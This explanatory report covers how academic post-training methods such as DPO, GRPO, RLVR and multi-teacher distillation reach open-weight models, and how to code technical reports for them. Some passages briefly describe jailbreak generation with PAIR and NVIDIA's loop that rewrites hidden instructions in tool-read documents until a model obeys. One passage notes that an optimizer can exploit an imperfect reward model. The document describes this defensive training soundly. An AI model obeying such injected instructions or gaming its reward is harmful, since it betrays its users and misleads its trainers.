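# Which academic alignment techniques reach released open-weight models

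## Post-training and what it means for a method to reach a released model

Post-training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Much research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their makers and users intend, proposes new post-training methods. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, counted at least 144 papers in every month of the first half of 2026 that proposed a way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which is only one branch of post-training research. It is harder to determine whether a given method is then used to train a model that the public can download.

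### Open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build several open models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that outsiders can replicate or modify the work. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. OLMo and Tülu, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are open source. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between the two because the company publishes much of their training data but not all of it.

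Licences vary too. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot asks inference services with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before they serve Kimi K3. But data and code matter more than the licence for tracing methods. Anyone can read the training code to see how Ai2 trained Tülu 3. A file of weights contains no such record, so for most open-weight models the developer's technical report is the only direct account of training.

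### From a text predictor to an assistant

Take one prompt through the stages: "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for 10?"

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text (33 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model). The result is a base model. Given the rice question, a base model may well continue with a second exercise about flour, because exercises on web pages tend to follow one another.

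In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers, such as "Each person needs 75 grams, so 10 people need 750 grams," and train the model to imitate them. The model then answers in the expected form, but it does not learn from this training which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

For that, developers collect comparisons. Suppose the model writes two answers that both reach 750 grams, one in a single line and the other after three paragraphs on the history of rice. An annotator prefers the short one. From many such choices developers can train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

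reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. With β too low, the optimizer finds answers that score well and read badly.

Preference optimization is the general term for training on comparisons. Its best-known shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pair of rice answers, without a separate reward model.

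The rice question also has a right answer, so a simpler method can be used. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program extracts the final number from the model's answer and checks whether it is 750. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most often paired with such rewards, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group. If five of eight answers are 750 and three are 700, training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the five.

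No short program can check whether a refusal was warranted or an answer was kind, so developers of recent models use other models to judge these qualities. When Xiaomi trained its open-weight model MiMo-V2-Flash, it had a language model grade answers for helpfulness and safety against written rubrics (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). The training signal for the behaviour that alignment researchers care about most therefore tends to come from the source that is hardest to check.

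### How the standard recipe changed

OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) set the first standard for post-training, with one round of SFT, then one of reward model training, then one of reinforcement learning against that reward model. Its datasets were very small by current standards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

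By 2024 developers were repeating the loop and replacing parts of it. Meta trained Llama 3 (July 2024) over six rounds. In each round, a reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, and Meta then ran SFT on those answers and DPO on comparisons. Lambert and Timbers (2026) note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that this recipe had no online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on answers it writes during training. Ai2's Tülu 3 (November 2024) ran SFT on about a million examples, DPO on about a million answer pairs, and then a short stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 checkable prompts, a method the Tülu 3 paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

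DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made that last, small stage the centre of the process. DeepSeek first ran GRPO on a base model with no SFT, producing R1-Zero, a model that reasoned at length. The company filtered more than 100,000 of R1-Zero's reasoning samples and used them to begin training a new model, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores stopped improving. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered samples, a quarter of them general queries, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mix of checkable problems and human preferences.

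Mixing everything in one run turned out to have a cost. Xiaomi's engineers describe a see-saw, in which training that improves one skill damages another. NVIDIA ran into a related problem: as the number of training environments grew, each domain supplied only a few samples per batch, which diluted what the model could learn about any one of them. The answer that spread in 2026 was to train specialists separately and merge them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model whose technical report documented it, in January 2026, and the procedure goes like this:

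1. Developers fine-tune one general model with SFT.
2. From it they train several specialists, the teachers, each with reinforcement learning on its own domain. Xiaomi's domains were search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety alignment.
3. A single student model answers prompts from all the domains in its own words. For each token it writes, the teacher for that domain supplies a score: the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's.

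Suppose the student, working on the rice question, writes "so 10 people need 700" and gives "700" a probability of 0.5. If the mathematics teacher gives that token 0.01, the score is ln(0.01/0.5), about −3.9, and training sharply lowers the token's probability. At "75 grams each," where the two models agree, the score is near zero. RLVR would have returned a single fail for the whole answer, without showing where the error was. The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from its own text, including its mistakes, whereas older distillation trained it to copy text the teacher wrote.

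DeepSeek adopted the approach for V4 (April 2026) with more than ten teachers. Unlike Xiaomi, it compared teacher and student over the entire vocabulary at each position, because the estimate from one sampled token was noisy and often made training unstable (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). NVIDIA also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026). It ran a broad RLVR stage before the first merge, then trained fresh teachers from the merged model and merged again (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

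In Xiaomi's report, the merged student matched or beat the best available teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the teacher's 93.9. A later paper from the Xiaomi team, *MOPD* (2026), compared the method with four alternatives on a smaller Qwen model, including mixed reinforcement learning and averaging the specialists' weights. The method scored 5.5 points higher than the next best on a normalised scale. Both sets of results come from the team that invented the method. None of the 12 benchmarks measures safety, although one of the teachers was a safety specialist, so they don't show how much of that teacher's training carried over to the student.

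The change also makes it harder to say which methods a model "used". DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation but still trained V4's specialists with GRPO, so someone who read only about the last stage would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had dropped GRPO.

Not every developer has switched to MOPD. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) with text-only SFT, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images, and does not mention MOPD. For MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026), Microsoft used a process closer to R1's. It trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Methods can also differ within a release. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports an MOPD stage for Super but none for Lightning.

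GLM-5 (February 2026) is harder to classify. Zhipu trained it through successive stages of reinforcement learning and then, according to *GLM-5* (2026), distilled from the final checkpoints of the earlier stages to recover skills that later training had eroded. Lambert counts this as MOPD in his textbook, while Lambert and Timbers classify the model under staged reinforcement learning. Neither is wrong, but the number of MOPD models depends on whether a teacher has to be a domain specialist.

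This history covers only documented recipes, and the makers of the most complex models have not published full details. Much of the sequence comes from Lambert's account, and he was first author of the Tülu 3 paper. The order of events is well established, but how typical each recipe was of its year is less certain.

### The stages of uptake

A method can "reach" a model in several senses, and people who claim that a method is widely used often conflate them. It helps to separate five stages by the evidence each one leaves.

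| Stage | Evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | A paper or technical report sets out the method | Whether anyone else can run it |
| Code released | The inventors post an implementation | Whether it works outside their experiment |
| Included in a framework | An implementation is on the main branch of shared training software, such as TRL or verl | Whether anyone switches it on for a serious run |
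| Stated in a released model's report | The developer reports training the model with it | Whether the effect survived the rest of training |
| Visible in behaviour | Tests on the downloaded weights show the effect | Whether this method caused it |

Methods stall between steps because each step depends on different people with different reasons to act. Authors release code to support a paper, while framework maintainers have to keep an option working for years. Of 1,598 general reinforcement learning methods in Pan's data, 37 reached any of seven frameworks. In a sample from 2025, 44 percent of the papers whose methods were included in a framework linked training code in their first version, the same share as among the other papers.

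Pan stresses that a method's inclusion in a framework does not mean developers use it. REINFORCE++, SAPO and GDPO, three reinforcement learning variants, are each available in at least three of the seven frameworks, but none of the 13 reports on large open-weight models that Pan read states that any of the three was used. One likely reason is that more than half of those reports describe an in-house training system, so the engineers could not simply turn on an option in public software. A method may also go unmentioned because a report omits such details. OpenAI's report on its open-weight gpt-oss models gives no detail on the reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence for or against the use of any method.

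A true statement in a report can still overstate what a user will find in the weights. Xiaomi's best teacher for BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, scored 51.7. The student scored 42.5 before merging and 45.4 after, so it gained less than a third of the difference. If the teacher's advantage had come from a published method, the report could have accurately listed that method as part of training even though the released model lacked most of its benefit. The same could happen with a safety method, and the developer may not have published the before-and-after scores that would reveal it.

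The stages do not always come in order, either. MOPD appeared in a released model's report five months before it had its own paper. The code for Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, was in a public framework four days before the paper came out. Recording each stage separately, with its date, is safer than assuming that a method seen at one stage has passed the earlier ones.

### Whose method it was

An academic technique is a method that first appeared in a research paper. This definition includes a lot of company work, so a record of uptake also needs to list each technique's origin as university, company, or mixed, based on the authors' affiliations.

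DPO and GRPO show why a count of adopted methods needs to record where each one originated. Both have papers, and developers of well-known open-weight models have used both. DPO came from a group at Stanford in 2023. Meta built Llama 3's post-training around it the following year, despite having a large research staff of its own, which is evidence that academic methods reach released models. GRPO came from DeepSeek, in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek then used it to train R1 and the V4 specialists. Counting those as two more academic successes would raise the total without adding evidence of academic influence, because DeepSeek was using its own method. When a different developer adopts GRPO, that does show the method spread, but from one company to another.

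Affiliations alone can give a misleading picture of where a method came from. The GRPO paper would be classed as mixed because it also lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, but the student authors from those universities did the work as interns at DeepSeek. Recording who led the work and whose computers ran it, alongside the affiliation class, avoids this mistake. It also helps to mark cases where the adopter and the inventor are the same organisation. For instance, MiniMax introduced the CISPO loss in its report on MiniMax-M1 and stated it again for MiniMax-M2, and only the M2 case is uptake of any kind.

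### Which releases count as deployed

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Most of them are hardly used. A method that appears in ten obscure releases has technically reached released models but has almost no users, so a count of uptake needs some measure of which models matter.

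*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the adoption of language models. It tracks about 1,500 models by their downloads, derivatives and token share. Downloads are requests to Hugging Face for a model's files. Derivatives are other models on the site that name the tracked model as their base and have more than five downloads. Token share is a model's share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models.

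The signals can give very different rankings. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million cumulative downloads, about twice Llama's 476 million, and it was the base of 69 percent of new derivatives in February. But in January DeepSeek and Xiaomi led open models on OpenRouter, with 31 and 27 percent of open-model tokens. Xiaomi had risen from nothing with MiMo-V2-Flash, which did not have comparably high downloads. People download small models to run and modify on their own machines, and they use very large ones through a hosting service.

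None of the three is a count of users. Automated tests inflate downloads, especially of small models, and a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions registers as a single download. The totals are also inconsistent. Lambert and Brand give 2.04 billion tracked downloads in one place and over 3 billion in another. Rankings and shares are more reliable. To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand propose a relative adoption metric, which divides a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 at 180 days. MiniMax M2.1 started above 4 but had dropped below 1 by day 90, so its launch week would have been a poor guide to its later use.

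Model size also matters because most downloaded models come from less well-documented training runs. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of tracked downloads, while the 13 reports that Pan read cover models of 100 billion and up. Small models often learn their abilities from larger models' outputs. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's written reasoning without running reinforcement learning on it. By May 2026 the Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads, nearly as many as R1's 24.8 million. A record of uptake should separate this indirect influence from direct use.

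Derivatives extend a method's reach in a similar way. When a developer builds a method into a base model, everyone who adapts that model starts with weights the method has shaped, even if they don't know about the method. In one snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantizations, which are compressed copies made without further training, and five were fine-tunes, whose further training may weaken or remove what the original developer put in. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 percent of the models on the site had a model card, the documentation page that goes with a model's weights, and that the cards grew shorter from parent to child. A family tree gives an upper limit on how far a method could have spread, but only testing the descendants can show how much of its effect remains.

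## How to read technical reports and model cards for the methods used

Turning developers' reports and model cards into a count of who used which method takes six steps:

1. Choose the models before reading about their training, and write down the rule for choosing them.
2. For each model, pick the document to read and save a dated copy.
3. Write coding rules that list the methods to look for and the evidence each code requires.
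4. Code every method for every model, and keep the sentence that supports each code.
5. Ask a second reader to recode part of the sample without seeing the first set of codes.
6. Report a range instead of a single percentage, because some developers will have left things out.

### Choosing models and documents

Abstracts of technical reports leave out a lot, so searching them for a method can miss relevant reports. Pan collected reports on large open-weight models by looking for reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. The search missed the Qwen3 report, although Qwen3 is the model associated with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method that all seven frameworks in the study now include. Pan also read 70 model reports in full. Judging by title and abstract, 40 of them did not seem to propose a new reinforcement learning method, but six of those 40 described a reusable one in the body.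 Abstracts can also omit safety work. The abstract of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mentions SFT, reinforcement learning and MOPD but not safety, though NVIDIA gave the model safety training at several stages.

It is safer to first choose the leading models by downloads and by token share on a fixed date, then look for whatever their developers published. Each model needs its own row even when one report covers two, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* does.

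The technical report is usually the most detailed document, but some models don't have one. Lambert and Timbers had to take their entry for DeepSeek-V3.1 from its model card. Recording the kind of document behind each code helps, because a short card leaves more methods unmentioned than a 60-page report. Papers about a whole model family need care too. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives GRPO with masked importance sampling as the family's reinforcement learning method, but it came out six months before Ultra. It is evidence of NVIDIA's general approach, and only Ultra's own report can show what the company did with that model.

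Documents also change after publication. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that offer their models through an API, and their record-keeping is a good example to follow. They linked every score to a web address, an access date and the exact passage, in more than 270 rows of evidence, and used the Internet Archive to recover older versions of pages. One rater did the scoring, and an independent co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike. Where no company met a criterion, the two searched archived pages and appendices for a counterexample before recording the absence. A coder should do the same before writing "not stated".

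Unannounced changes to hosted models can lead readers to match a model's behaviour with the wrong training report. DeepSeek's API has accepted the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but the model it refers to has changed several times. Someone who tests that name and then reads the V3 report may be comparing one model's behaviour with another's training. With open weights, testers can avoid this by downloading a specific version of the files and recording its identifier.

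### Five codes

Pan's reading of 13 large-model reports supplies a workable set of codes.

| Code | Evidence required | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated as used | The developer ties the method, by name or citation, to this model's training | GRPO in Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Variant under another name | The mechanism matches, with a different name or a small change | "Keep Routing" in DeepSeek-V3.2 |
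| Tried and dropped | The developer tested the method and left it out | Clip-higher, a change to how far one update can move the model, in MiniMax-M1 |
| Source of the method | The method first appeared in this report | The CISPO loss in MiniMax-M1 |
| Not stated | A full search finds none of the above | Any reinforcement learning method in gpt-oss |

Variants of published methods are the hardest to identify. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Rollout routing replay trains the model using the same experts it used when it wrote an answer. DeepSeek does this in V3.2 but calls it Keep Routing, so searching the report for the original name finds nothing.

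The same method can have different names, even within one company. Masked importance sampling drops a token from the update when the copy of the model that generated it and the copy being trained assign it probabilities that differ too much. NVIDIA uses that name in the Nemotron 3 family paper, describes the masking without naming it in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and calls it IcePop in the Ultra report. The coding rules should therefore give each method's known names, its original paper and a one-line description of the mechanism.

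One name can also cover different procedures. NVIDIA uses "MOPD" for both the procedure in the rice example and the one in the second distillation stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super. In the rice example, the mathematics teacher's low probability for "700" gave that token a score of about −3.9. In the second distillation stage, NVIDIA smooths the teacher's target so that no token can score below about −0.22, which makes the correction for a badly wrong token much weaker.

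A second reader shows whether the rules work. When Pan labelled 140 papers twice, the labels matched for 129, or 92 percent. Raw agreement can flatter a coding scheme in which most entries are "not stated", though. Suppose two readers each give that code to 90 percent of entries and "stated" to the rest. They would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

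kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92 percent observed agreement, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, which is only moderate. It helps to report agreement separately for the entries that at least one reader coded as something other than "not stated".

### From silence to a range

A method missing from a report is "not stated" rather than "not used", because the developer may have used it without saying so. The developer may consider it a trade secret or too ordinary to mention, or may have covered it in an earlier report. Only a direct statement, such as an account of trying the method and dropping it, supports "not used".

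Suppose someone checks the technical reports and model cards for 20 models to see whether one university method was used. Six developers say they used it, two describe a variant, three say they tried it and dropped it, and nine don't mention it.

- The lower bound assumes that none of the silent developers used it: (6 + 2) / 20 = 40 percent.
- The upper bound assumes that all of them did: (6 + 2 + 9) / 20 = 85 percent.

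The bounds are 45 points apart because nine of the 20 reports don't state whether the method was used. If variants don't count as the same method, the range becomes 30 to 75 percent, so the rule on variants has to appear next to the result.

Excluding the reports that don't mention the method gives a usage rate of 8 out of 11 developers, or 73 percent, which is probably too high. Developers have more reason to mention a method they used than one they never tried, so those who didn't mention it probably used it less often than the others.

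A coder can sometimes narrow the range. If four of the nine silent reports describe every post-training stage fully enough to rule out the method, a second upper bound of 65 percent is reasonable, as long as the coder says that it depends on this judgement.

Pan used this kind of worst-case counting to test whether papers whose methods reached a framework had more often trained models of at least 30 billion parameters. The difference remained even when Pan counted every unreported size against it, with 12 of 31 such papers training models that large, compared with 23 of 150 others. A difference in the number of new settings reversed under the same test, and Pan drew no conclusion from it.

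### Coding Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) is among the more detailed ones, and it still produces several hard cases.

| Method | What NVIDIA reports | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Two stages, the second with examples of up to 512,000 tokens | Stated |
| RLVR with GRPO | One run over all environments, with 16 answers per prompt | Stated |
| MOPD | Two rounds | Stated |
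| Masked importance sampling | IcePop masking during distillation | Stated |
| PivotRL | Trains several teachers on the turns of expert runs where the model is unsure what to do | Stated, NVIDIA's own |
| RLHF with a generative reward model | Several rounds for the chat teacher | Stated |
| Matching the teacher's whole distribution | No gain, and worse results on some agentic benchmarks | Tried and dropped |
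| DPO | No mention in the account of post-training | Not stated |
| Deliberative alignment | Safety data kept from Nemotron 3 Super | Stated, through Super's report |
| PAIR | No mention, though NVIDIA used it for Super | Not stated |
| Automated attacks for the agentic safety teacher | A loop in which one model attacks another | Disputed |

"Tried and dropped" applies only to the model being reported on. In the row on matching whole distributions, NVIDIA dropped the technique, but DeepSeek used it to train V4. NVIDIA also warns against reading its result as proof that the technique doesn't work.

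A coder who read only Ultra's report would miss that NVIDIA used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. NVIDIA doesn't name the method there, but it says it kept 45,000 safety examples from Super, and in Super's report it says those examples follow deliberative alignment. For each prompt, NVIDIA first generated a short reasoning trace on why the request might be unsafe, then a final response based on that trace. A classifier removed responses that were still unsafe. For Ultra, NVIDIA translated the examples into six languages, translated them back to check them, and dropped the 10 to 15 percent whose meaning had changed. The final set has about 135,000 examples, all based on deliberative alignment.

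Following such references can also lead a coder to claim too much. PAIR is a university method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies. NVIDIA used it to find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, for Super's reinforcement learning. Ultra's reinforcement learning also included safety environments, but NVIDIA says it refreshed the data. It states that the safety examples for SFT carried over but doesn't say whether the PAIR prompts did, so PAIR is "not stated" for Ultra.

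The agentic safety teacher is even harder to classify. NVIDIA trained it to resist instructions hidden in material that the model reads through a tool, such as a résumé or a support ticket. Nemotron 3 Super rewrote each hidden instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. A program then checked whether the model in training called the tool the attacker wanted. The loop looks a lot like PAIR, but NVIDIA cites no source for it, so readers could fairly code it as either a variant of PAIR or NVIDIA's own method. That choice matters a great deal when counting the university safety methods that reached Ultra, so the count should be given both with and without this one.

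None of these codes shows that the safety training worked. NVIDIA reports how much of each teacher's advantage the final model recovered on 11 benchmarks. The figures range from 17 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to 173 percent on a test of command-line work. No benchmark among these 11 or in the final evaluation measures resistance to hidden instructions or jailbreaks.

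The methods a coder finds in a report depend as much on the list they check for as on how they read it. Pan coded the same report for 13 widely available reinforcement learning methods and found one, masked importance sampling. A coder looking for filtered pretraining data would need yet another list.

### What model cards show

For many models, the card is the only document. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

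| Item | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Nearly all of these models have a card, compared with 67 percent across the whole site in the study by Laufer and colleagues. The share with a use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model, depends on which policies are counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including them would nearly double the share, to about 40 percent. The narrower count better measures what someone learns from the card.

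Popularity did not predict how much a card covered. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google cards tending to contain many of these keywords and Qwen cards tending to contain few. Choosing popular models therefore won't produce a well-documented sample. But all 500 models are popular, so we can't conclude much from this about how they compare with obscure ones.

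The keywords came from risk categories published by NIST, the US standards agency. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. These counts show which subjects the cards mention, but not what the developers did in training. "This model may produce harmful content", "we trained the model to refuse requests for weapon designs" and "we did no safety training" could all score the same. A card that describes DPO on pairs of refusals might score zero. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, with no account of how anyone tested the model. Keyword counts are useful for deciding which cards to read first.

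### Methods inherited from other models

Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which developers often train on another model's outputs without saying so, and users then can't tell where a model's refusals or manner came from.

NVIDIA is unusually open about which models generated its training data. Its Ultra report names at least ten models from five outside developers. For the chat data, Zhipu's GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, and NVIDIA's reward model picked the best. Whatever preference training Zhipu gave GLM-5 therefore had some influence on the answers that Ultra learned to imitate. But the report identifies the source of its office-work examples only as "a strong model". It also lists MiniMax 2.1 as the source of search examples reused from Super, while Super's report lists MiniMax-M2.

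Reward models also pass preferences from one model to another. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLHF with the reward model it had already built for Ultra.

A model trained with the help of another model does not always inherit its safety behaviour. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a small model with safety built into its pretraining to teach an ordinary model of the same size. The student became more resistant to attack when the teacher scored the student's own text, but when it learned from text the teacher had written, it could end up less resistant than a model with ordinary safety post-training. This result comes from one pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters each, but most of the outside data in Ultra's SFT is also text written by other models. Inheritance belongs in its own column, with the name of the other model and what it supplied.

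### Copying from secondary tables

Surveys can save readers the work of classifying each model's training methods themselves. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods of about 40 models in one table. Four of its rows show how far readers can trust such a table.

| Row | Methods listed | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 1.3B to 175B (InstructGPT) | SFT, RLHF with PPO | Lambert and Timbers give SFT, a reward model and PPO | Agrees |
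| Meta, 8B to 405B (Llama 3) | SFT, DPO | Lambert and Timbers add a reward model and selection of the best answers, over six rounds | Incomplete |
| DeepSeek, 236B (DeepSeek-V2) | DPO, GRPO | Lambert and Timbers give SFT and GRPO for the next model, V3 | DPO needs checking |
| NVIDIA, 340B (Nemotron-4) | DPO, RPO | NVIDIA's report has the DPO paper in its reference list | Plausible, not confirmed |

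PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and RPO is NVIDIA's own method, related to DPO. The first three comparisons are weak checks because Lambert and Timbers also summarise other people's reports. The fourth uses a primary source, *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), but a citation of DPO shows only that NVIDIA knew of the method. To confirm any of the four rows, a coder would need the passage where the developer describes the training.

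The survey's table is inconsistent in its Amazon row, where one methods column lists DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback and the other lists only SFT. Its openness labels are also unreliable. Kumar and colleagues mark NVIDIA's 340B model as closed, although NVIDIA released the weights, so a coder who used the table to select open models would miss it.

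## Preference optimization: which methods appear in released models

DPO has a clearer record of reaching released models than any other academic technique for preference training. It came out in May 2023, when most open models described as aligned had been trained only with SFT. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took until that autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and Ai2's Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of open post-training research.

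Much of that research proposed changes to DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants into four families, by data, learning framework, constraint and model property. Few of them appear in the training recipes of well-known models.

### The DPO loss on one answer pair

For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, DPO training minimises

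loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

- π(chosen) is the probability that the model in training writes the whole chosen answer, which is the product of its probabilities for each token.
- π_ref(chosen) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. The log of the ratio shows how much more likely the answer has become since then.
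- β works as it does in RLHF, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

Take the rice question again. The chosen answer gives 750 grams in 20 tokens, and the rejected one takes 200 tokens because it includes the history of rice. Suppose that partway through training the log-probabilities look like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
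| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −12 | −150 |
| Model in training | −10 | −155 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −5 |

The margin between the log-ratios is 2 − (−5) = 7. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.7), about 0.40. The loss started at 0.69 because both log-ratios were zero and σ(0) = 0.5. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of σ(−0.7), about 0.33. That weight shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

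DPO can do without a reward model for the following reason:

1. The RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer the probability π_ref × exp(reward / β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives β × log(π / π_ref) + β × log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, puts the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer at σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected). Both answers share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel. This matters because nobody could compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer.
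4. What remains contains only the two models' probabilities. Maximising the probability of the annotators' choices gives the DPO loss.

In the example, the model's rewards of 0.2 and −0.5 give an implied 67 percent chance that an annotator picks the short answer.

DPO takes little compute, and its loss can be written in about four lines of code. Ai2 reports in *Tulu 3* (2024) that DPO took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model.

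It also has a well-known weakness in that its loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probabilities had instead moved to −14 and −159, the log-ratios would be −2 and −9 and the margin would still be 7, so the loss would be identical. But the model would be about a seventh as likely to write the preferred answer as before training. Lambert describes a training run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the preferred answer's probability drifted down.

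### What the variants change

| Method | Origin | Change to DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | Google DeepMind | Replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, (margin − 1/(2β))² |
| KTO | Stanford and Contextual AI | Needs no pairs. Compares the log-ratio of each answer, labelled good or bad, with a shared baseline |
| ORPO | KAIST | Drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the SFT loss |
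| SimPO | University of Virginia and Princeton | Drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token and requires a minimum margin γ |
| APO | Ghent, Stanford and Contextual AI | Scores the chosen and rejected answers in separate terms, to control which way each one moves |
| Length-normalized DPO | The original DPO paper | Divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens |

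IPO sets a target for the margin, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If annotators always preferred the same answer, a model trained with DPO could go on widening the margin indefinitely. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5. The rice pair's margin has already reached 7, so its IPO loss is (7 − 5)² = 4 and the next update reduces the margin. The formula varies between sources, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a version whose target is 1/β, or 10 in this case. Anyone reproducing a recipe therefore needs the developer's code as well as the name of the method.

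Length normalization changes which answer has more influence on the update. In plain DPO, the long rejected answer supplies 5 of the 7 points of margin. Dividing by length gives log-ratios of 2/20 = 0.1 for the chosen answer and −5/200 = −0.025 for the rejected one, so the rejected answer supplies a fifth of the margin. These numbers are much smaller, which is why Ai2 used a β of 5 where plain DPO commonly uses 0.1. With that β, the loss on the rice pair is −log σ(5 × 0.125), about 0.43.

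SimPO scores each answer by the trained model's own average log-probability per token. If this is −0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.775 for the rejected one, then with β = 2 and γ = 1 the loss is −log σ(2 × 0.275 − 1), about 0.94. The loss is high because the scaled difference between the answers, 0.55, is less than the required margin of 1. SimPO saves memory by not using a reference model, but its loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

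ORPO adds the term −λ × log σ(log(odds of chosen / odds of rejected)) to the SFT loss, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and λ sets the term's weight. A developer can use ORPO in place of SFT followed by DPO.

KTO's advantage is that it can train on single answers labeled good or bad, which a thumbs-up button can provide, while DPO needs someone to compare two answers to the same prompt. KTO also weights good and bad answers separately, an idea from research on how people weigh losses against gains.

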